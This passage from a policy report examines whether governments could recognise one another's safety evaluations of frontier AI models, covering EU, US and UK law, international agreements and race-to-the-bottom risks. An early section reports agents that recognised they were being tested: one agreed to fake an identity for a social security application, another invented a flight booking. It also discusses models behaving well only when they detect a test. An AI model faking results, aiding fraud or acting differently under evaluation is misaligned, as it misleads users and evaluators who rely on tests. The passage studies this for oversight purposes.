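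Secrecy also limits repeatability. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons, and keep a large part of each test private so that developers can't train models on the answers. It suggests giving more detail to trusted governments than to the public. The advice is sensible, but it means a host can't properly check a sensitive result from the published report and needs a confidential arrangement with the institute that ran the test.

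### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its instructions suggest that it is being tested. In the joint exercise, one agent agreed to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number, but called the task an "exercise" and warned the user to behave responsibly in real life. In English alone, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. Some of the simulated tools were unrealistic enough to reveal that the task was a test.

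More realistic tools seem to help. Baek and colleagues rarely saw an agent mention the simulation, and only in a flight-booking scenario. There, one agent couldn't open the booking site, decided it was in a "demo/test environment", and made up a reservation.

But these counts include only cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers still don't know how to measure this. The true number could therefore be much higher.

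A model that suspects it is being tested may appear more or less dangerous than it is. The agent with the false identity may have been more willing to do harm because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test exaggerated the danger. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test would understate the danger. A partial parallel in finance is the American banks that began adjusting their accounts shortly before federal examiners arrived.

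Repeating the test might not expose the problem. If a second country uses the same tasks and tools, the model can respond to the same clues in the same way, and the two results will agree. A host would learn more from a second test that looked different, or from records of how people use the model.

### Who could repeat the test

A host that doubts a foreign result could try to rerun the test, if it has the means. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues published an analysis of who did what in the Network's three exercises. They separated control over a test's design (the tasks, the definition of harm and the scoring) from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computers and access to the models.

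In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office in one each. Canada and Kenya took part in two exercises, but the reports don't record either of them running a model.

Kenya's role in the agent exercise shows the difference between the two kinds of control. Its institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and reviewed the results. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the test or reuse the tools.

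The evidence comes from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. A missing record doesn't prove that Kenya or Canada couldn't run the tests, and either may have preferred a different role. Canada's position suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation.

Dividing up the work isn't a fault in itself, since recognition would save little money if every country had to repeat every test. Australia, Japan and Korea all reviewed Singapore's scoring of the English results. But a reviewer who checks the scores on an existing transcript can notice that a judge misread an answer and still may not notice that a different prompt would have produced a much worse one.

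A host whose officials helped with a test therefore may not be able to repeat it. It would need the tasks and scoring instructions, suitable computers and staff, and access to the same version of the model. Access is easiest with an open model, which a government can download and keep. Access to a closed model depends on the developer, who may refuse or may have replaced the tested version. By contrast, a foreign regulator who wants to recalculate a bank's capital ratio needs only the bank's records.

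Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and keep the right to use the tasks and tools afterwards. Their case is strongest for testing in different languages. The AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network has no Indian member. The Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had no documented way to change the judge and rerun the test.

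## What current AI laws and agreements say about foreign evaluations

As of December 2026, no country appears to treat another government's safety evaluation of a leading AI model as equivalent to its own. A government can always read a foreign report and act on it, and several have promised to share results or work on common methods. But the EU, the United States and Britain have no law under which passing a foreign test satisfies a domestic requirement for these models. The closest provisions are an EU rule about foreign testing laboratories, which covers other kinds of AI, and a Californian clause about incident reports.

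### The EU's rule for foreign testing bodies

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with particular uses and for general-purpose models. A system that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients can count as "high-risk". Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Many providers can do this check themselves, but for some biometric systems and many medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body must do it. A certificate from a notified body in one member state is valid in all 27.

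Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a testing body outside the EU to do the work of European notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with the country where the body is established. The body must also meet the requirements for notified bodies, which cover matters such as independence, competence and confidentiality, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

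Under such an agreement, the EU would recognise a foreign evaluator but not foreign rules. A Korean laboratory working under Article 39 of the AI Act would test products against European requirements, so Korea couldn't attract business by relaxing its own rules. The laboratory could still apply the European rules leniently to win customers. No such agreement seems to exist yet, and one would have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin to apply.

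### Why general-purpose models are different

Article 39 doesn't apply to a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because general-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

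A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without anyone's prior approval. No notified body takes part and nobody issues a certificate, so a foreign test has no European approval to replace. By contrast, a foreign clearing house needs ESMA's recognition before it can serve European banks, so an equivalence decision is valuable to it.

Foreign tests can still count as evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, and Meta refused. Signatories must use qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they can't find a suitable evaluator after searching. They must also give the Commission's AI Office any reports those evaluators produce, or explain why they didn't use any outside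 evaluators.

The Code's criteria for evaluators concern expertise, information security and confidentiality. They don't require evaluators to be based in Europe, so a developer could apparently submit a test report from a British or American institute. The AI Office would have to consider the report but would not have to agree with it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test models itself. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also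 order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The EU therefore has the means to check a foreign result but no procedure for accepting one. Even sharing results confidentially could be awkward, because Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify unless the arrangement were worded to include it.

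### California's clause on federal rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains the clearest example of substituted compliance in AI law, though it doesn't apply to foreign rules. The act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards. The state doesn't test the models or set a pass mark.

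Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that announces it will follow the federal standard instead is treated as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it follows that standard.

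California keeps some control when it defers to a federal standard. A developer that breaks the designated standard also breaks California law, so the state can still punish it. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent. The European Commission, by contrast, can keep an equivalence decision in place for years because ending it would be disruptive.

The US federal government may already have produced a rule that the Office could designate. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Office would first have to compare the details. Even read generously, the clause wouldn't help a foreign institute, because it covers only federal standards and only incident reports.

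### American pre-release testing

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, is the federal government's main text on testing. It required several agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

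The order has no clause on evaluations by foreign governments. It is unclear whether a body such as AISI could be a trusted partner under the order, which names only AI developers and researchers as recipients of the government's assessments. If AISI did count as a partner, the American test would come first because of the 30-day period.

The order also bars reading this section as authority for a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that one has emerged anyway. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but some of its evidence comes from the companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It received approval for a broad release about two weeks later.

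The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

This secrecy would make it hard for another country to find the American system equivalent to its own. When the EU judges a foreign regime for clearing houses, it looks first for legally binding requirements and effective enforcement. The American framework is officially voluntary, its text is secret and its benchmark is classified. The NSA may well run excellent tests, but a host country would have to take that on trust or negotiate access to classified work, which only a few close allies could hope to get.

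### When access became an export

The US government showed in June that it could use export controls to restrict foreign access to American AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after the executive order. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them. A company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities.

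The restriction covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

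The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. It also notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

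A foreign institute that tests a closed model generally has to use it remotely or get a copy from the developer. If remote use counts as an export, a British or Canadian safety test of an American model could require an American licence. According to Mayer Brown's description, the June letter made no general exception for safety testing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed the letter's text.

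The controls lasted less than three weeks. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic announced their removal late on Tuesday, 30 June, and expected Fable 5 to return worldwide the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. He was referring specifically to these models and did not disclaim the power to restrict others in the same way.

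### Washington and the British testers

In September the administration took a gentler approach. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

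The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" because "they're American companies".

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

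The administration apparently changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that AISI could again have early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. The Straits Times carried a Reuters story that also relied on the Telegraph. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies Reuters questioned responded immediately.

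Later events support the report. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release. Someone in the US government must at least have tolerated this. It is unclear whether the US tested the model first, and whether the White House has dropped the policy or made an exception for Britain.

There is a reasonable case for the American request. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to share before the software's owners have fixed them, and each additional tester is another place from which someone could steal the model. Washington asked for a delay and, as far as anyone has reported, not a permanent ban. If an American review takes the full 30 days, though, a British test might begin after a model is on sale. AISI could then test the public version like any other customer, but would still need the developer's help to test the model without safeguards.

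### Depending on another country's consent

AISI may have more experience testing frontier models than any other government body, but its access to American models has always depended on voluntary arrangements with the companies. When the White House asked those companies to wait, Britain had no legal right to insist on access. It could only lobby, which worked this time because Washington was willing to listen.

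A recognition agreement between two countries can fail because of a third country that never signed it. For AI models, that third country is usually the United States. For example, if Canada had agreed to rely on British tests of new models before letting its government departments use them, it would have had no British test of Mythos 5.1 in September, even though neither Canada nor Britain had done anything wrong.

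Financial regulators have a similar problem, but the host has more leverage. If India refuses to give ESMA information about a clearing house, ESMA can withdraw its recognition of the clearing house. Britain has no comparable approval to withdraw from an American model. It could perhaps pass a law banning untested models from its market, but this would deprive British firms and public services of the best models, so the threat might not be very believable.

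The EU has stronger formal powers, because a developer that refuses the Commission access to a model risks a large fine. But an American export control could forbid the access the Commission demands. The developer would then have to break one government's law or stop selling the model in Europe. The Commission could force the model off the European market but still be unable to test it.

Open models largely avoid this difficulty once released, but the models governments most want to see early are mostly closed and American.

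### What governments have promised one another

Five international arrangements deal with AI evaluations, though one is still a proposal. The last column of the table shows each one's step of reliance, from sharing information up to harmonisation.

| Arrangement | Members or signatories | Notable absences | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China, India | Sharing information, with some joint tests |
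| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | A call for harmonisation |
| UK-Canada partnership, October 2026 | UK and Canada | Everyone else | Sharing information |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | US, China, India, Germany, Google, Meta | Sharing information, with plans for harmonisation |
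| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | None yet | Not yet known | None yet |

None of the four existing arrangements obliges a government to accept another government's evaluation results. Canada belongs to all four, while the United States belongs only to the Network.

The Network is the most practical of the four, since its members have run tests together and written a guide to good practice. UK AISI says the guide is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models. A member can ignore the guide without breaking any promise. The White House also asked companies to withhold models from another member's institute, even though the United States is a member.

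### Britain and Canada

The UK and Canada have renewed their AI partnership, which dates from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Those practices might include a developer's way of protecting its models from theft, but they don't include test results, such as a British finding that a model can break into a company network.

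The partnership is more concrete about sharing information. The two countries plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and they can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the US, Australia and New Zealand. They could use those channels to share the details of dangerous tests that institutes keep out of their published reports. They have promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

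Britain and Canada would be good candidates for a first recognition agreement because they are close allies, they already have a way to exchange secrets, and their institutes have worked together in the Network. But so far they have agreed only to explore coordinated tests, which suggests that other countries are not close to recognizing each other's evaluations.

### The Call for Control

The Call for Control asks for much more, according to the summary in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies would have to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider creating an international body that could set standards, check compliance and bring countries together when AI reaches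 agreed levels of capability.

Recognition would have a clearer purpose if countries made testing compulsory, because a developer would then need some government's approval or at least a completed test. The Call also asks governments to ensure that countries in every region can use "trusted evaluation". Most countries can't build a Zero Energy, so they would probably have to rely on somebody else's tests. But the Call doesn't explain who would decide which evaluators to trust.

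The Call's signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission, which represent significant markets and have several testing institutes between them. The absence of the US, China and the UK is a more serious problem for the Call, because most frontier developers are in the US and China, and the UK's institute has some of the best access to American models.

### The Paris Declaration

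The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) comes closest to laying foundations for mutual recognition of evaluations. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK signed it on 9 November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The format would help a host notice, for instance, that two institutes had used different safeguards or given a model different amounts of time. It would help much less with the dangerous results that signatories can withhold.

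Another passage refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could use this wording to recognise a standard written abroad but still require its own institute to do the testing. The declaration does not specify which foreign standards would be good enough or what would happen if one of them became weaker.

Having companies sign alongside governments is useful because the companies control the models. They agreed to support evaluations by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording would presumably allow a developer to make a British institute wait for an American review, as happened in September. OpenAI and Anthropic also can't guarantee that their own government will permit the access they promise.

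### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring in the missing powers when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact on 30 November. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no agreed text yet, so "independent checks" could mean anything from a company hiring its own evaluator to governments accepting one another's tests.

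The G20 includes the US, China and India, none of which signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. It works by consensus, so any of the three could block or weaken a clause on foreign testing. The Straits Times notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but suggests his position may be shifting. A modest promise might help Britain more than an ambitious one that Washington won't sign. If G20 members agreed to let their developers give models to other members' testing institutes, AISI would have some protection against a repeat of September.

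## Whether recognising AI evaluations would start a race downward

No country yet treats another's evaluation of a leading AI model as equivalent to its own, so nobody can directly observe how recognition would affect standards. The next best approach is to check whether the conditions for a race downward hold in AI, then look at what governments have done when strict AI rules seemed to put them at a disadvantage.

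### Can developers choose their tester?

Developers currently have little reason to look for an easy test, because no law in the EU, the US or Britain requires them to pass one before launching a model. They also can't escape the EU's rules by settling elsewhere, because the AI Act covers any system sold or used in the EU, wherever its provider is (Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2023). Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU before they put a general-purpose model on the market there, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) notes.

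Developers already have some choice over who tests their models. They mostly decide which institutes see a new model early, and under the EU's Code of Practice they pick the outside evaluators whose reports go to the AI Office. Recognition would make this choice much more valuable to developers. Moving a test to another country is also far easier than moving a bank, because the developer only has to give a foreign institute remote access to the model.

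The US government limits this freedom, because most leading developers are American and it has shown that it can restrict foreign access to their models. A developer might therefore have to choose among institutes that the US government tolerates, and these wouldn't necessarily be the strict ones.

### What would a lenient government gain?

Investment by AI companies and early use of their products would give a government more reason to loosen its evaluations than testing fees, which alone would be little incentive. Clark and Hadfield (2020) worried in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that countries would slow or forgo regulation to stay competitive.

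Some evidence from finance suggests that a welcoming regulator attracts investment. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) cites two studies that link regulatory sandboxes for financial technology to higher venture investment. In a sandbox, firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. But countries with growing technology industries may be more likely to open sandboxes in the first place, and a regulator can help firms without being lenient.

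The Spanish think tank Funcas argues in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) that delaying the AI Act would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the scale, capital or technological independence it lacks. This seems right about where companies locate, since a country with few data centres and investors won't become an AI power by offering an easy test. But an easy test might bring it new products sooner, and that could be enough to tempt a government whose businesses complain of falling behind.

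### What if the harm crosses borders anyway?

In the earlier example of two countries, A and B, the strict country, B, could keep out harm by refusing the lax country's approvals. That works for a faulty medical chatbot, which mostly harms patients in the hospitals that buy it, but not for a model that is good at hacking. Criminals in A could use a carelessly approved model to attack hospitals in B, even if nobody in B can buy it.

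In that example, each country had testing business worth 4 when developers needed both approvals. Under recognition, if only one tester was lax, it took all 8, and its lax testing did harm of 3 in each country. The table shows the results when A is lax and B is strict.

| | B recognises A's tests | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reaches B only through recognition | A 5, B −3 | A 1, B 4 |
| Harm reaches B anyway | A 5, B −3 | A 1, B 1 |

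If the harm crosses the border anyway, refusing recognition improves B's result by 4 instead of 7, because B gets its business back but still suffers the harm. More generally, if a share q of the harm reaches B without recognition, B gains this much by refusing:

4 + 3 × (1 − q)

A's results are the same in both rows. Refusal cuts A's result from 5 to 1, when A could have had 4 by testing strictly. Refusing recognition therefore protects B less than before but deters A just as well.

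To deter A, B needs to make its threat before A relaxes its tests. The threat is also useless if A is lax for some reason other than attracting business. A might lack skilled testers, for example, and B would then suffer most of the harm whatever B did.

Cross-border harm also weakens B's reason to test strictly. Suppose strict testing costs B an extra c. If A is lax and B refuses recognition, B gains this much by staying strict:

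3 × (1 − q) − c

If A is lax and all of the harm crosses the border (q = 1), B bears the cost c of strict testing and gains nothing from it. B would do better to relax too, so standards would fall in both countries even without recognition. But if A is strict, B gets 4 − c from strict testing and 1 from lax testing, so it prefers to stay strict as long as c is below 3. Each country therefore wants to match the other, whereas with recognition each is tempted to relax even when the other is strict.

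The example makes B's position look slightly worse than it is, because a strict test of a dangerous model also shows B's hospitals what attacks to expect. The example still suggests that B should care how well A tests, even if B never intends to recognise A's results.

### Can a host tell a careless test from a careful one?

A host country finds it hard to judge a foreign test from the score alone. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models what can happen when a government can't tell good testers from bad ones. In the model, AI companies must use private regulators of high or low quality. A high-quality regulator spends more on tools and staff, at a net cost of 1, while a low-quality one catches nothing. Companies can see which kind they face, and some develop AI safely only under a high-quality one.

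If the government pays every regulator a flat fee g, the good one earns g − 1 and the bad one earns g. Raising the fee doesn't help, because the bad regulator still earns more. Paying regulators only for the violations they catch doesn't work well either, because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and so has few violations to catch and be paid for. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

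Government institutes don't work for profit, and many of their staff presumably want to find dangerous behaviour. But if a host gives every institute the same recognition, a careful institute that puts more work into elicitation gains no more standing than a careless one.

Some signs of quality are visible if the host asks for them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model, adjusted for each evaluator's independence and access:

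total = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Access would have a weight of 1.0 for an evaluator who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for one who can only send it requests. For equally independent evaluators, 1,000 hours of the weaker access would count for less than 300 hours of full access. Mehta stresses that these weights are placeholders. The measure would expose a hasty test, but not a test by evaluators who had plenty of time and access and used both badly.

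### The EU's postponement

The clearest recent case of a government relaxing AI rules is the EU's delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, less than a week before many of the duties were due to begin. The duties will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems built into products.

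The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards firms needed were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. But officials also wanted to help European business. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

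A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027*, 2025). Critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026).

The practical reasons for delay were real. Before the Commission's proposal, Ahern had warned that standards work would run into 2026 and leave little time to prepare. This problem could have forced a delay even if the EU had no foreign competitors.

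It doesn't explain everything in the new law, however. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to support their learning. The postponement also gives some systems a lasting exemption, because a company that launches a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But the law also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and it left the main duties on developers of general-purpose models in place.

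This looks like competitive pressure on standards, but only partly like a race. Cyprus Mail reports that the EU had earlier weakened some environmental laws after complaints from business and the US government. Giving in to a powerful ally is bargaining rather than undercutting a rival. Badly designed rules may also have contributed. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, researchers describe the AI Act's rules as hard to change but not hard to remove, and call the recent changes a "partial retreat".

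The EU relaxed its rules without recognising anyone else's tests, so this is good evidence that governments feel pressure to relax their rules, but it doesn't show how much pressure recognition would add.

### Products withheld from strict markets

Developers can also put pressure on a government by launching elsewhere first. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports that 11% of them (about 41) arrived late in the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% (about 26) in the UK. Most models therefore reached both markets without delay.

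The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was the main regulatory cause of delays there. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though they warned that enforcing it might. Their data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the study can't show how developers will respond to compulsory testing.

The dispute over Apple's new Siri assistant shows how a conflict of this kind can go. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU when the assistant launched elsewhere. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple claimed that the Commission's reading of the law would expose users' data and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. The Commission replied that Apple had merely asked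 for an exemption and that EU law was "non-negotiable" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

The Commission did not relax the rule to get the product, at least at first. But this dispute was about competition law, and Europeans were left waiting for a phone assistant. A government might find it harder to hold out if the missing product were a model its companies needed for their own software security.

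### Choosing among the EU's sandboxes

The AI Act requires EU countries to provide sandboxes where developers can test AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, before selling them. Developers may have some choice of sandbox, and the Act calls for countries to recognise participation "mutually and uniformly". Within the EU, this arrangement comes closest to the conditions in which a race might start, because several authorities supervise similar work and each accepts what the others have done.

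Ahern, a law professor in Dublin, fears "sandbox arbitrage". Governments want their sandboxes to attract AI businesses, and some developers may prefer an authority with a reputation for being easier to deal with. The benefits to developers would be limited, because a sandbox can't waive the law or certify that a system complies. But it gives the developer a report that later assessors must take positively into account. It also protects developers from fines under the AI Act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, and this protection is more useful under an authority that reads the Act generously.

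So far, the race downward is a prediction. When Ahern surveyed preparations in mid-2025, Spain had a working sandbox that had accepted 12 of 44 applicants. An authority that turns away most applicants has little need to lower its standards to attract more, although one with empty places might lower them.

The EU has since moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. The 2026 law also allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox and extends the Commission's power to set detailed rules for the national ones. Once more sandboxes are open, researchers could check whether developers favour the most lenient authorities. That would be a much better test of the race argument than the EU's postponement, because recognition would already be in place.

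### Signs of tightening

Much of what governments did in 2026 made AI oversight stricter. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August. The US set up pre-release testing, and more than twenty governments called for compulsory tests. The US became more demanding even though it had the most developers to lose, which is the opposite of what a simple race downward would predict.

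These changes don't rule out a race later. The EU has barely begun to use its new powers, and the American system is officially voluntary. Governments acted partly because models had become better at hacking, and fear of this may have outweighed a competitive pressure that still exists.

The "Brussels effect" could also raise standards. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites researchers who think the AI Act may become a global standard in practice. This is more plausible for testing than for some other duties. A developer that tests a model thoroughly for the EU learns about dangers the model poses everywhere, and it would look reckless to ignore them elsewhere. Safeguards are easier to vary by country, and a developer can launch later in a strict market. The effect would also weaken if the EU accepted an easier foreign test.

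### Competing for access to models

Countries may compete for early access to AI models rather than for company headquarters, as the usual race argument assumes they would. Governments mainly want to test models from a handful of companies, most of them in the US and China. A British or Japanese institute can't realistically expect to attract OpenAI's headquarters, but it can hope to see the company's next model before launch. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for this access might soften its findings to keep it, even if no company ever moves.

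Thurnherr worries that an institute would lose a developer's cooperation if secrets leaked, but a harsh report could damage the relationship too. To avoid this, the institute could spend less time on elicitation, leave out an awkward test or choose milder words, all without falsifying anything. Mehta adds that outside evaluators, including national institutes, often have less access than companies' own testers, so they usually have more access to ask for.

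This argument rests on incentives, and it doesn't show that any institute has softened a finding. AISI's alarming report on Zero Energy seems to be only weak evidence against the argument. The report supported OpenAI's own rating of the model and came out after the launch, so it probably did OpenAI little harm. A finding that contradicted a developer shortly before a launch would be a harder test of independence.

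Another way to check for softening is to compare an institute's reports on open and closed models, because an institute that can download a model has less reason to please its developer. If its reports were milder than other evaluators' only on closed models, that would suggest the institute was softening them. Researchers would need evaluators who don't depend on the same companies, and there are few of those. They could also compare AISI with the EU's AI Office, which can now demand access by law.

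Recognition could make it harder or easier for developers to punish institutes for being strict. If hosts recognised only one institute, developers would need its report and couldn't easily refuse it access. If hosts recognised ten, a developer could refuse access to the strictest and get a report from another. Institutes would still be competing to be lenient, even though no company had moved.

### What researchers expect

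Thurnherr expects shared evaluation standards to reduce arbitrage and adds that, with fewer conflicting demands to manage, companies could spend more on safety measures. Mehta favours national authorities linked by mutual recognition agreements and a shared reporting format, modelled on the Basel bank rules. But a shared format could hide big differences in how carefully institutes test, much as Basel's common capital ratio could hide weak supervision.

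Clark and Hadfield, both affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote, go further and propose that private regulators compete for AI companies' business. Governments would set the required outcomes and police the regulators. They expect competition to attract money and talent to regulation. They admit that private regulators have a mixed record, and cite credit rating agencies' role in the 2008 financial crisis as one warning.

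Most of the pessimists describe something other than mutual recognition under well-enforced shared standards. In Ahern's account, developers seek out the most lenient authority because authorities apply the same law differently. In Bova and colleagues' account, careless regulators do well because nobody punishes them for what they miss. Howell and Ifayemi fear that the common standard itself will be low. Only this last fear is an objection to shared standards as such. Thurnherr partly shares it, warning that a method may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

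## How a recognition arrangement could keep its standard

Most of the pessimists' worries concern tests that nobody checks, and a host country can address this in the terms of recognition. If A and B, the countries in the earlier example, want to accept each other's AI evaluations without lowering their standards, they could base most of the terms they need on what went wrong in finance.

### What the host agrees to accept

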